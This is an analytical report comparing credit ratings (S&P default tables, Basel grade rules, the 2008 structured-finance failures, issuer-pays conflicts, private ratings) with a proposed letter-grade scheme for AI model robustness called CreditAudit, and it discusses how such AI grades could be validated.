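### Default rates down the scale

S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) covers companies worldwide from 1981 to 2024, a period with 3,556 defaults. For each starting year, S&P takes all companies with a rating on 1 January, follows them for one, three, five or seven years, and counts the defaults. The table gives the averages over all starting years, and the share of companies that still had the same letter one and five years later.

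| Grade | Default within 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | Same grade after 1 year | Same grade after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.34% | 0.49% | 87% | 50% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.28% | 0.47% | 88% | 54% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.71% | 89% | 60% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.67% | 1.42% | 2.15% | 87% | 56% |
| BB | 0.56% | 3.18% | 6.00% | 8.50% | 79% | 35% |
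| B | 2.93% | 10.60% | 16.37% | 20.23% | 75% | 26% |
| CCC to C | 26.12% | 41.07% | 48.18% | 48.83% | 45% | 3% |

Over one year, the default rate roughly triples from A to BBB, then rises 4-fold from BBB to BB, 5-fold from BB to B, and 9-fold from B to CCC and below. Other agencies' records show a similar pattern. KBRA, a smaller American agency, reports in its *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026) that the ten-year default rate was nearly 18 times as high for ratings below investment grade as for investment-grade ratings.

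The order is less certain at the top, where AAA companies defaulted slightly more often than AA companies over three, five and seven years. S&P attributes such reversals to small samples and considers both groups very unlikely to default. So even 44 years of records aren't enough to show that AAA companies are safer over these periods.

The 2026 edition adds 2025, when defaults fell by 19%, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*. Sheridan (2026), in *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*, reports that no investment-grade company defaulted that year, although one defaulter had been investment grade a year earlier. He also quotes the new edition's five-year default rates for two of the finer grades, 0.41% for A− and 2.31% for BBB−.

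S&P measures how well its ratings order companies with the Gini ratio. This is 100% if every company that defaulted had a lower rating than every company that didn't, and 0% if the ratings did no better than chance. Take one company that defaulted and one that survived. The chance that the defaulter had the lower rating, counting ties as half, is

(1 + Gini ratio) / 2

The average Gini ratio is 82.9% over one year, which means the ratings order about 91% of such pairs correctly. Over seven years, the ratio is 69.2%, and the ratings order about 85% of pairs correctly.

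Ratings predict default better over one year than over longer periods, partly because S&P revises them as trouble approaches. The median defaulter was rated B+ seven years before default, B− nine months before, and CCC about a month before. In an average year, S&P upgrades 8.5% of companies and downgrades 10.9%, while 1.5% default and 7.4% lose their rating for other reasons. An evaluator who grades an AI model once and never revises the grade loses this advantage.

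How often ratings change also depends on what the agency rates. In KBRA's *Global Rating Stability and Transition Study* (2026), over 99.3% of securities first rated AAA kept that grade for a year, compared with 87.3% of S&P's AAA companies. The gap doesn't show that KBRA's ratings are better, because KBRA counts individual securities and S&P counts companies.

Withdrawn ratings can distort all these figures. After three years, 15.6% of the companies that started as BBB no longer had a rating. S&P keeps them in the total when it calculates the 0.67% in the table, which is probably the main reason its *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* has a higher three-year figure of 0.91%. S&P also tries to track companies after it stops rating them, and these companies account for 14.8% of all recorded defaults. AI models drop out much faster, because developers replace them within months. If buyers abandon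 the unreliable models first, a record of only those still in use will look too good.

### Why no fixed share of borrowers is AAA

The agencies base an AAA rating on a company's own ability to pay its debts, not on its rank among other companies, so the number of companies in each grade can change with the economy. In 2009, S&P downgraded 19.1% of companies and upgraded 4.8%, and another 4.2% defaulted. In 2021, it upgraded 10.1% and downgraded 5.4%.

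Neither year could have looked like that if each grade had held a fixed share. If the pool stayed the same, total steps down would have to equal total steps up.

Quotas would also hide differences between industries. S&P rates 82.5% of leisure and media companies below investment grade, but only 10.9% of insurers. An evaluator who split each industry at its quartiles would give insurers and leisure companies the same mix of letters, so readers couldn't use the letters to compare an insurer with a cinema chain.

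But rating agencies don't promise a default rate for any letter, and the one-year rate for BBB companies has ranged from zero in many years to 0.99% in 2002. Banks that use their own grades have to be more specific about the default rate each grade implies.

### A probability for every grade

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, lets some banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they need. The conditions are strict because a bank that underestimates risk can hold less capital. The committee's *IRB approach* requires at least seven grades for companies, banks and governments that have not defaulted, and one more for those that have.

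Each grade needs a written description, criteria for assigning it, and a probability of default. This makes the scale anchored, meaning that each grade is tied to a stated level of an outcome. The probability must be a long-run average of one-year default rates, with each borrower counted equally however much it owes. At least one of the bank's data sources must cover five years or more, with a mix of good and bad years. A bank without enough defaults of its own can match its grades to a rating agency's and use the agency's default rates, if it can show that the two scales and definitions of default are comparable.

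The Committee also requires a bank that puts a large share of its borrowers in one grade to have convincing evidence that the grade covers a reasonably narrow range of default probabilities and that every borrower in it falls within that range. A bank whose customers are alike can keep them together, but it can't avoid distinguishing between borrowers by calling them all average. It also can't add plus and minus signs just to look more precise, because a modified grade counts as separate only if it has its own criteria and its own default probability.

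Banks must review their estimates at least once a year and compare the predicted default rate for each grade with the actual rate. They must add a margin of caution where data are poor, and the estimates must perform well on data the bank did not use to produce them.

The Committee wants outsiders to be able to reproduce a grade. CreditAudit probably meets this requirement better than many banks do, because anyone can reproduce its grades from the published scores. But CreditAudit doesn't state the probability of any outcome for its four grades, so an annual review would have no prediction to test.

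### Eighteen defaults where the bank expected ten

Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers in a grade with a predicted default rate of 1%, and 18 of them default within the year. The bank expected 10. If each borrower defaults or survives independently of the rest, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 3.15

Eighteen defaults is therefore about 2.5 standard deviations above the predicted number. The exact binomial probability of 18 or more defaults is 1.4%. At the usual 5% significance level, 16 would have been enough to reject the prediction.

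But borrowers don't default independently, because a recession hurts many of them at once. A common way to allow for this is to assume that a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls below some threshold, and that these values partly move together. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two borrowers, and a threshold that gives a 1% default rate on average, the expected default rate in a year with economic conditions Z is

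Φ[(−2.33 − √0.2 × Z) / √0.8]

where Z is 0 in a middling year and negative in a bad one, and Φ again refers to the normal distribution. The formula gives a default rate of about 0.5% in a middling year, 1.8% when conditions are one standard deviation worse, and 5.5% when they are two standard deviations worse.

Averaged over all possible conditions, the probability of 18 or more defaults in a year is about 17% (about 16% with a correlation of 0.1). Eighteen defaults are therefore strong evidence against the prediction under one assumption but quite ordinary under the other.

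The bank's other grades can help show which explanation is right. If they also had nearly twice as many defaults as predicted, the economy is the more likely cause. If their defaults matched the predictions, something is probably wrong with this grade. The bank may have set its probability too low, or included borrowers who belonged in a lower one. One year has only a small effect on the long-run average. After nine years at exactly 1%, a year at 1.8% raises the ten-year average to 1.08%.

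This check works poorly for the safest grades. A bank that has 200 borrowers in a grade with a 0.05% annual default rate expects one default every ten years. If the true rate were three times as high, the bank would see no defaults in about three years out of four, and might take decades to notice.

AI models can fail together from a shared cause, as borrowers can in a recession. One such cause is a template that is hard for most models, like CreditAudit's template 07. A change in the kind of work that users bring could also affect every model a company runs. Evaluators who count failures without accounting for shared causes will too often conclude that a grade is wrong.

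### Ratings for this year and ratings for the cycle

Whether 18 defaults contradict the grade also depends on whether the bank meant it as a point-in-time or a through-the-cycle rating. A point-in-time rating reflects current conditions, so borrowers move down the scale in a recession and back up in a recovery. A through-the-cycle rating is meant to hold through both, so borrowers mostly keep their grades while the default rate in each grade rises and falls.

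Suppose 1,000 identical borrowers each have a 1% chance of default in good years and a 3% chance in bad years, and good and bad years are equally common. A point-in-time system puts them all in its 1% grade in good years and its 3% grade in bad years, and both predictions hold. A through-the-cycle system leaves them all in a 2% grade. That grade predicts 20 defaults a year, but there are typically about 10 in a good year and about 30 in a bad one. A bank that tested each year separately would often reject the grade, even though 2% is exactly the long-run average default rate.

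Agency ratings are closer to the through-the-cycle type. Among companies that S&P rated B, 0.25% defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009. BBB companies in 2002 defaulted about four times as often as B companies in 2007, although B is two letters lower. But S&P downgraded nearly a fifth of all companies in 2009, so the ratings partly followed the economy. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allows such mixtures. It requires banks to look further than a year ahead when they assign a grade, although the default probability attached to the grade covers one year.

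Global Credit Data's *Large Corporates PD and Default Rate Report 2025* (2025) pools the internal ratings of more than 50 banks. For investment-grade companies, the banks' through-the-cycle estimate of the probability of default was 0.22%, and the observed default rate was 0.14%. For speculative-grade companies, the figures were 2.82% and 1.10%. The estimates could be higher than the observed rates because banks must add a margin of caution, or because the observed rates reflect good years. Comparing two averages can't separate these explanations.

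An AI model's grade can cover either its performance with today's prompts and tools or its performance on whatever users may try over its lifetime. CreditAudit does neither very clearly. It tests routine variations in the prompt, but only on one occasion and with one set of questions, so a buyer can't tell whether an AAA grade is meant to hold for a new kind of task.

### What an anchored grade still hides

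A grade can pass every annual check and still contain borrowers with very different risks. Suppose that of the 1,000 borrowers in the 1% grade, 900 have a default probability of 0.5% and 100 have one of 5.5%. On average, 4.5 borrowers in the first group and 5.5 in the second will default, for a total of 10, which matches the grade's 1% rate. But a tenth of the borrowers account for more than half of the defaults. A lender who charged everyone for a 1% risk would overcharge 900 of them and lose money on the rest.

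Kealhofer, Kwok and Weng (1998), in *Uses and Abuses of Bond Default Rates*, argued that real grades look much like this. They worked at KMV, which estimated each borrower's default probability from its share price and debts. These estimates varied widely within each letter grade and overlapped between grades, so some BBB companies looked as safe as some AA companies. A few risky companies pulled up each grade's average, so the typical company was safer than its grade's published default rate suggested. They also simulated default histories and found that even an average over decades can be far from the true rate, because defaults cluster in bad years. The within-grade results depend on the accuracy of KMV's estimates, which the company sold as an alternative to ratings.

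In April 1982, Moody's added the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to most of its letter grades, so a bond that had been A became A1, A2 or A3. *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) used the change as a natural experiment. Normally, an agency changes a rating because something has happened to the company, so it's hard to tell whether investors are reacting to the rating or to the event. In 1982, Moody's refined its ratings for all the bonds at once, without advance notice and without any change in the companies. If the prices of bonds with good numbers then moved differently from those of bonds with bad numbers, the numbers were probably the cause.

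Bond prices rose when the new rating was better than investors had expected and fell when it was worse. Share prices moved in the opposite direction, and the total value of the company didn't change. This pattern is consistent with the ratings giving investors new information about risk. Lenders gain if a company is safer than they thought, because they are more likely to get their money back. Shareholders lose, because more risk raises their possible profits while their losses stay limited to what they invested. Option prices also implied that the shares would be less volatile after a better-than-expected rating.

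The old letters had therefore left out information that investors were willing to pay for, even though investors could already read the companies' accounts. But a price reaction shows only that investors believed Moody's. It doesn't show whether A1 companies went on to default less often than A3 companies. Default records are better evidence of that. The five-year default rates that Sheridan quotes for A− and BBB−, which are three small steps apart, differ more than fivefold.

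The same letter can also carry different risks for different products. S&P Global's *Ratings* reports that 0.34% of AAA companies defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49% of AAA structured finance issues (securities backed by pools of loans or other assets), a rate about ten times as high. An AAA for answering multiple-choice questions and an AAA for running office software could differ as much in risk, even if the evaluator used the same formula for both.

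### What would count as a default for an AI model

Even default has to be defined, and changing the definition would change the default rate of every grade. Of the defaults that S&P Global Ratings recorded in 2024, 59% were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company persuades its lenders to accept less than it originally promised. S&P does not count a late interest payment as a default if the company pays within the agreed grace period. The Basel rules instead treat a borrower as in default when a payment is more than 90 days overdue or when the borrower is judged unlikely to pay in full.

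A default does not in itself determine how much investors lose. When the Australian lender AxsessToday defaulted in 2018, investors in its secured bonds got all their capital back, while those in its unsecured bonds got about 34%, as Sheridan recounts.

An evaluator of AI models would have to answer the same questions before counting anything. At least three outcomes could take the place of default.

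| Outcome | What to count | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regression after a prompt change | Changes after which accuracy on the buyer's own test falls by more than a set amount | Careful developers discard bad prompts before release |
| Failed agent run | Runs that end without a correct result | Failures also depend on the task, the model's accuracy and the surrounding software |
| Incident | Cases of harm or lost service per million requests | Incidents are rare, and companies may not report them |

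Incidents are the closest to default in seriousness, but they may have little to do with how steady a model is under rewording. Failed agent runs matter to the buyers Song and colleagues have in mind. Regressions are the closest to what σ measures, and they should be common enough to count.

For regressions, σ even gives a prediction. If a model's scores follow a normal distribution, the difference between its scores under two randomly chosen prompts has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The probability that a change of prompt lowers the score by more than 5 points is then

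Φ[−5 / (√2 × σ)]

This gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.2% at CreditAudit's three cut-offs of 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04, and 8.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which has a σ of 2.63. An evaluator could publish these figures as definitions of the letters, so that AAA would mean a regression rate of no more than 0.3%. If buyers of AAA models then logged 1,000 prompt changes and found 18 regressions instead of 3 or fewer, the scale would need correcting. It might well be wrong at first, because ten templates provide little evidence about rare, large drops, and scores on a buyer's own task are likely to fluctuate more than an average of three tests.

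### The data a validation would need

The evaluator would have to fix the definition of failure and publish the grades before the outcomes occurred. It would also need a count of all the prompt changes or agent runs, including the successful ones. Otherwise, a popular model would look worse than an obscure one because more people used it. The evaluator would also have to keep following models that companies had stopped using.

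Sample size is a harder problem. Suppose 5% of prompt changes cause a regression in AAA models and 10% do in BBB models. An evaluator needs about 430 independent prompt changes in each grade for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level. A few busy companies could supply that many, but changes to the same model aren't independent. If outcomes for the same model have a correlation of just 0.05, then *m* changes to one model are worth only

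m / [1 + 0.05 × (m − 1)]

independent ones. However large *m* becomes, this never exceeds 20. CreditAudit's four AAA models could therefore supply the equivalent of at most 80 independent changes, and its three BBB models 60. A proper comparison would take at least 22 models in each grade, which is more than CreditAudit tested altogether.

The grades would also have to predict something that accuracy doesn't. Across the 13 models, σ and the mean score have a correlation of −0.58, so a record in which AAA models failed less often might only show that better models fail less often. One way to separate the two is to fit

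log-odds of failure = a + b × μ + c × σ

to the results, with extra terms for the difficulty of the task. Steadiness adds something only if *c* is clearly above zero. Pairs with similar accuracy, such as GLM-4.5 and Flash-Lite, would be especially informative.

CreditAudit contains no test of this kind, because Song and colleagues didn't compare their grades with failures in agent runs or in deployed systems.

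Evaluators could run a modest first test without waiting for failures in the field. Rabanser and colleagues have already measured how much accuracy agents lose when someone rewords their instructions. Evaluators could run CreditAudit's 13 models through the same agent tasks and check whether those with a low σ lose less accuracy. Thirteen models are too few to estimate a failure rate for each letter grade, but a strong relationship would at least show that steadiness on multiple-choice tests carries over to agent tasks.

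## How credit ratings failed, and which failures carry over to AI

Rating agencies made their most damaging mistake when they rated securities backed by new kinds of mortgage. They had decades of data on company defaults but almost none on these mortgages, and they gave the securities the same letter grades they gave companies. After 2008, investigators and economists also found problems with who pays for ratings, laws that depend on them, and how slowly they change. Some of these problems already affect grades for AI models, while others are so far only analogies.

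### How risky loans became AAA securities

Structured finance turns a pool of loans into several securities, called tranches, that take losses in a set order. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the others are worthless. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of loans, bonds or tranches from other pools, divided into tranches of its own.

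*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains tranching with very small pools. Suppose a pool holds three loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and is split into three equal tranches. The junior tranche fails if any loan defaults, the middle one if at least two do, and the senior one only if all three do. If defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 0.1% chance of failing (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), one hundredth of the chance that any given loan defaults.

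Now suppose that one year in ten is bad, and that each loan has a 55% chance of default in a bad year and 5% in any other. Each loan still has an overall default risk of 10%. But the chance that all three default is now

0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ = 1.7%

| Tranche | Chance of failure, independent loans | Chance of failure, with shared bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| Middle | 2.8% | 6.4% |
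| Senior | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Both columns add up to 30%, because the pool loses the same amount on average in both cases. The bad years only move risk from the junior tranche to the senior one. A rater who judged every loan correctly but assumed that loans default independently would understate the senior tranche's risk by a factor of about 17.

An agency rating company bonds could judge each borrower separately, but to rate CDOs it had to estimate how defaults were related. Errors grew when issuers pooled tranches a second time. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and defaults within a pool had a correlation of 20%. The senior tranche of each pool earned AAA. They then combined the middle tranches of all 40 pools into a second CDO, whose middle tranche also earned AAA. The table, which omits plus and minus signs from the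 ratings, shows what happens to both AAA ratings if the assumptions are wrong.

| True conditions | Senior tranche, first round | Middle tranche, second round |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation of 40% | A | B |
| Correlation of 60% | BBB | C |
| Default risk of 7.5% | AAA | BBB |
| Default risk of 10% | A | Below the scale |

The first-round senior tranche is safer than its downgrade suggests. Doubling the default risk lowers its expected payoff by only 0.01%, but the investment grades are so close together that its rating still falls several steps. The second-round tranche loses half of its expected payoff.

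Mortgage CDOs were mostly of the second kind, and their pools were poorly diversified. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that about 70% of the average pool consisted of securities backed by home loans, and about 75% dated from 2005 and 2006. The FCIC, which investigated the crisis for Congress, found that CDOs also created new demand for the lower-rated mortgage tranches, which had been hard to sell.

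Correlation affects CreditAudit's grades too. If Seed-1.6-Flash's scores on the three tests had been perfectly correlated, instead of partly cancelling out, its σ would have been (1.91 + 2.72 + 1.49)/3, or 2.04, right at the cut-off between A and BBB. Song and colleagues measured these correlations instead of assuming them, but ten templates are too few to estimate them precisely.

A company that combines several models runs a risk more like that of a senior tranche. Suppose it asks three models every question and goes wrong only if all three fail. If each model fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, the company goes wrong 0.1% of the time, but that rate could be 1.7% or more if a shared cause, such as a hard template, makes the models fail together. Separate grades for the three models can't show how often this happens.

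### One scale for every kind of debt

Coval and colleagues report that by mid-2007, about 60% of the world's structured products had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of company bonds. Moody's then downgraded 36,346 tranches of these products in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. The average downgrade in 2008 was 5.6 notches, where a notch is one step on Moody's scale, such as from A1 to A2. In 2002, a very bad year for company bonds, Moody's downgraded 30% of them, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. Benmelech and Dlugosz interpret the size of the downgrades as a sign that the original ratings of structured products were inflated.

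Ratings performed worst on securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, reports that agencies had downgraded 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006, and 91% of those issued in 2007, to below investment grade. Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated the agencies, attributed their models' failures partly to a lack of data, since nobody had seen how the newer high-risk mortgages would perform when house prices stopped rising.

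Even before the crisis, the same letter meant different things for different types of debt. *Credit ratings across asset classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) compared these types using Moody's records. The accuracy ratio measures how well ratings across all levels separate debt that defaulted from debt that didn't, and random ratings score zero. The version published in the Review of Finance gives these figures for 1980 to 2010.

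| Type of debt | A-rated issues that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds (sample) | 0.00% | 0.44 |
| Government bonds | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Company bonds | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

The low accuracy ratio for structured finance shows that these ratings were much worse at ranking securities by risk, as well as too generous. If every rating had been too high by the same number of notches, investors could have corrected for it by subtracting that number, but doing so would not have fixed the ranking.

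Agencies had told investors and regulators that letter grades were comparable across types of debt. S&P's president told Congress in 2011, "We have always had one scale". Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) quotes Moody's making a similar claim to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Since June 2015, an SEC rule has required agencies to have procedures for weighing default risk consistently across everything they rate. Yet Bond Case Briefs' *Muni Default History Poses a Ratings Riddle* (2015) gives a ten-year default rate of 0.32% for municipal bonds rated Baa, Moody's equivalent of BBB, which is lower than the 0.49% for companies rated Aaa. Cornaggia and colleagues expect rules requiring comparable performance to be hard to implement.

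Regulators also considered the more modest fix of adding ".SF" to the rating of any structured product. Coval and colleagues viewed such a suffix as a warning label. Suffixes would suit AI ratings well, because schemes already use top grades for safety, energy use and stability. CreditAudit's AAA would be harder to misread if it always appeared as, say, "AAA (prompt changes, multiple choice)".

### Raters paid by the companies they rate

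Under the issuer-pays model, the party that wants a rating chooses the rater and pays for it. The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* dates the arrangement to 1970 and puts the three large agencies' share of all ratings at about 98%. Structured finance made this conflict of interest worse because a few investment banks brought in so much of the business. In 2006, structured finance supplied 44% of Moody's revenue, compared with 32% from corporate bonds.

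Levin's subcommittee found emails that show commercial pressure on ratings. An S&P analyst complained of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". A Merrill Lynch banker accepted a higher fee from Moody's on the understanding that the two sides would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts.

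Ratings can become too generous even if every rater is honest. Suppose two agencies each make errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. If an issuer asks both for an opinion and publishes the better one, the published rating will be 0.56 notches too high on average. With three agencies, the figure is 0.85. Both figures double if the security is complicated enough to raise the typical error to two notches. Publishing every opinion would let investors average two of them, which would remove the bias and reduce the typical error from one notch to 0.71.

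In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) model this kind of shopping in a market where some investors take ratings at face value. They find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, and that agencies understate risk more in booms than in recessions. They recommend that issuers pay before seeing the rating, and that every rating an agency produces be made public.

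The evidence for ratings shopping is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rater were more likely to be downgraded, as we would expect if some issuers had hidden worse opinions. But over 80% of tranches had two or three raters. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, the opposite of what simple shopping predicts. It also found that agencies went beyond their own models when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. If so, competition influenced the opinions themselves, and publishing every opinion would not have solved the problem.

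Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA share of 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 with the share that could be AAA under the rating agency's own model. In 84% of cases the agency allowed a larger share, and the average increase was 12.1 percentage points. The increases were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the lowest fifth, the agency added 26.8 percentage points to a model share of 42.6%, while in the highest fifth it added almost nothing.

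Griffin and Tang tested several explanations for how the adjustments might have improved on the model, including the manager's experience and extra protection such as insurance, but none accounted for the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also later had more downgrades. By the agency's own model and default standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. Griffin and Tang also cite Becker and Milbourn, who argue that more competition between agencies had lowered the quality of ratings.

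Agencies can also sell other services to the companies they rate. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, a study by Baghai and Becker, used Indian data because India requires agencies to disclose such business. According to Money and Banking's summary, *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, agencies that sold an issuer other services rated it 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not. Issuers that bought these services then defaulted more often than others with the same grade, so better knowledge of the client doesn't explain the higher ratings.

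A link between fees and ratings does not always indicate bias. Slides from XBRL US (2019) attribute one such link, in municipal bonds, to the extra work agencies did on bonds that had lost their insurance. Cornaggia and colleagues have better evidence of a conflict of interest, because the most generous ratings went to whichever type of debt earned the agencies the most. They also considered whether issuers can more easily shop for favorable ratings when debt is hard to assess, but municipal and government bonds are also hard to assess and received the least generous ratings.

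The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform of 2010, did little to change who pays for ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Levin's subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. Money and Banking instead favors disclosure and more competition. Full disclosure would remove Bolton and colleagues' main objection to competition, which is that issuers can hide ratings they don't like.

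AI developers could shop for grades with only one evaluator by submitting several versions of a model and publishing the best result. Suppose a model's true σ is 1.83, which is an A in CreditAudit. With ten templates and normally distributed scores, the model has about a 13% chance of a measured σ at or below the AAA cut-off of 1.30. If a developer submitted five equally steady versions, and the errors in their results were independent, it would have a 49% chance of getting at least one AAA. An evaluator can prevent this by registering every submission in advance and publishing all the results.

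Quartile cut-offs give some protection against grade inflation. An evaluator that must place about three-quarters of its pool below AAA can't please every developer, whereas nothing limited the share of CDO tranches that could be AAA. But fixing the share of top grades doesn't protect against a developer that picks its best version or helps choose the templates.

### Private ratings at insurers

The issuer-pays model is causing similar arguments today over private letter ratings, which go only to the issuer and selected investors. American life insurers use these ratings to show how risky their investments are, which determines how much capital they must hold. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that US insurers held $352 billion of securities with private letter ratings at the end of 2023, up from $190 billion in 2020.

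Smaller agencies rated most private securities. Institutional Investor cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that the big three rated about 1,000 in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from roughly 2,000 to 7,000. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that commercial pressure may push small agencies towards higher ratings (*BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025)). Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) describes how such worries grew after the collapse of Tricolor, an American car lender, although the rating agency KBRA had already put Tricolor on watch for a downgrade.

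The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sets standards for American insurers, once compared its staff's ratings of 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private ratings were three notches higher on average. The Royal Gazette reports that the NAIC retracted the review after the industry objected.

A much larger study from Columbia Business School, covering over $4 trillion of assets, reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026), it found that private ratings systematically understate risk. Private Equity Wire reports that securities with private ratings were about twice as likely to suffer credit losses as those with the same public rating, and that the private ratings were two to three notches too high. KBRA, which issues private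 ratings, disputes the findings (Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*).

In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) partly defend the raters. They also estimate that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth three notches, but find that a substantial part of it comes from lower liquidity (the bonds are harder to sell), which a rating of default risk isn't meant to include. Liquidity can't easily explain the Columbia result, however, because a bond doesn't suffer credit losses just because it is hard to sell. The raters were therefore probably too generous, but by less than three notches.

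In August 2024, the NAIC gave its staff the power to challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. Insurance Business reports that the power took effect in January 2026 and applies to ratings more than three notches from the NAIC's own view. KBRA's *Private Credit* says the start was delayed.

The comparison with credit ratings matters most for confidential tests of unreleased AI models. Outsiders can check a public grade such as CreditAudit's, but not one that only the developer and a few customers have seen.

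### Rules tied to a letter

Much of the demand for AAA securities came from laws and investment policies. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many pension funds could not buy anything below investment grade. These rules depended on a security's rating, whatever assets backed it. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that an investor barred from buying B-rated loans could still buy an AAA tranche backed by a pool of them.

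Rules like these also make downgrades more harmful. When agencies downgraded mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008, some holders had to sell any that lost investment grade, as the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* describes. Many sold at once, so prices fell further.

A study by Almeida and colleagues, also summarised by Money and Banking, shows that a downgrade can hurt a company even if nothing has changed in its business. Agencies rarely rate a company above its own government, so when they downgrade a government, they tend to downgrade companies already at that ceiling too. These companies' ratings fell 0.7 notches more than those of other companies in the same country. They also cut investment more, and their borrowing costs rose more.

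Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other measures of risk. But insurers answer mainly to state regulators, and their capital requirements still depend on ratings, including private ones. Drexler and Polacek found that when regulators proposed higher capital charges, the life insurers with the most to lose sharply increased their use of private ratings. Rules that attach consequences to a rating boundary give borrowers, banks and insurers a reason to influence the ratings.

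A company that refuses AI models graded below A creates the same incentive. If the grades come from quartiles, a change in the pool of graded models can also change which ones the rule allows. A rule that sets a limit on the measured number, such as a σ of no more than 2 points on a named version of the test, and allows for measurement error would be safer. Even then, the company should test a model on its own prompts before replacing it for just exceeding the limit.

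A credit downgrade can make a borrower riskier, because the borrower then has to pay more interest and may lose access to loans. This problem doesn't carry over to AI. A model answers questions just as well after a downgrade, so AI evaluators have less reason than credit rating agencies to hesitate before downgrading.

### Late downgrades

Enron, an American energy company, kept its investment-grade ratings until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, although its bond prices had pointed to trouble for weeks. The agencies usually argue that a rating describes long-run prospects and should not follow every piece of news. If it did, investors whose rules depend on ratings would have to buy and sell the same bonds repeatedly.

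A rater that has better information should use it, even though stability is a reasonable aim when the news is noisy. S&P had revised its CDO model by the summer of 2005, but Levin reports that it delayed using the new model for more than a year while it debated whether to retest existing CDOs. Its staff expected the results to require downgrades. In July 2006, S&P also introduced a stricter model for mortgage securities, which required 40% more protection against losses for BBB subprime tranches, but it did not apply the model to securities it had already rated. Moody's did the same with its own revised model. An investor could therefore have bought two similar securities with the same rating, one of which would not have earned it under the current model. S&P later adopted a policy of retesting existing ratings within a year of changing a model.

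AI Energy Score made a similar mistake on a small scale when it left older models' stars unchanged in December 2025. RiskRubric set out to avoid this problem, and Sima announced that it would refresh its grades every month.

Monthly updates can make grades unstable when measurements are noisy. If a model's true σ is exactly on a cut-off, each new audit is equally likely to put it on either side. An evaluator that always publishes the latest result will then change the grade every two months on average. If it waits for two audits in a row that disagree with the current grade, the average is six months. But a real decline then takes at least two months to show up in the grade, which is a large part of the time many models stay in use. The evaluator could avoid most of this trade-off by publishing the new σ and its interval immediately and applying the two-audit rule only to the letter.

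### A scale that moved without the risk

For many years, Moody's rated American municipal bonds on a separate, stricter scale. Cities and states rarely defaulted, so an A-rated municipal bond was much less risky than an A-rated corporate bond. In 2010, Moody's moved municipal bonds to the scale it used for other debt. Many ratings rose, although the borrowers' finances had not changed.

The change helped economists separate the effect of a letter from the effect of the risk behind it. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen used it to study municipal borrowing costs and found that yields fell on bonds that received higher ratings. According to the slides from XBRL US, which draw on this research, investors rely on ratings because the municipal market is opaque. A city with $100 million of debt saves $100,000 a year for every tenth of a percentage point off its interest rate. Jess Cornaggia told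 Fortune that taxpayers had paid for the older, stricter ratings through higher interest.

If investors had fully understood the old scale, the new letters should have had little effect. Some investors may have been slow to translate between the scales, while others may have followed rules that required a particular letter regardless of the type of bond. Both explanations could plausibly apply to buyers of AI models too.

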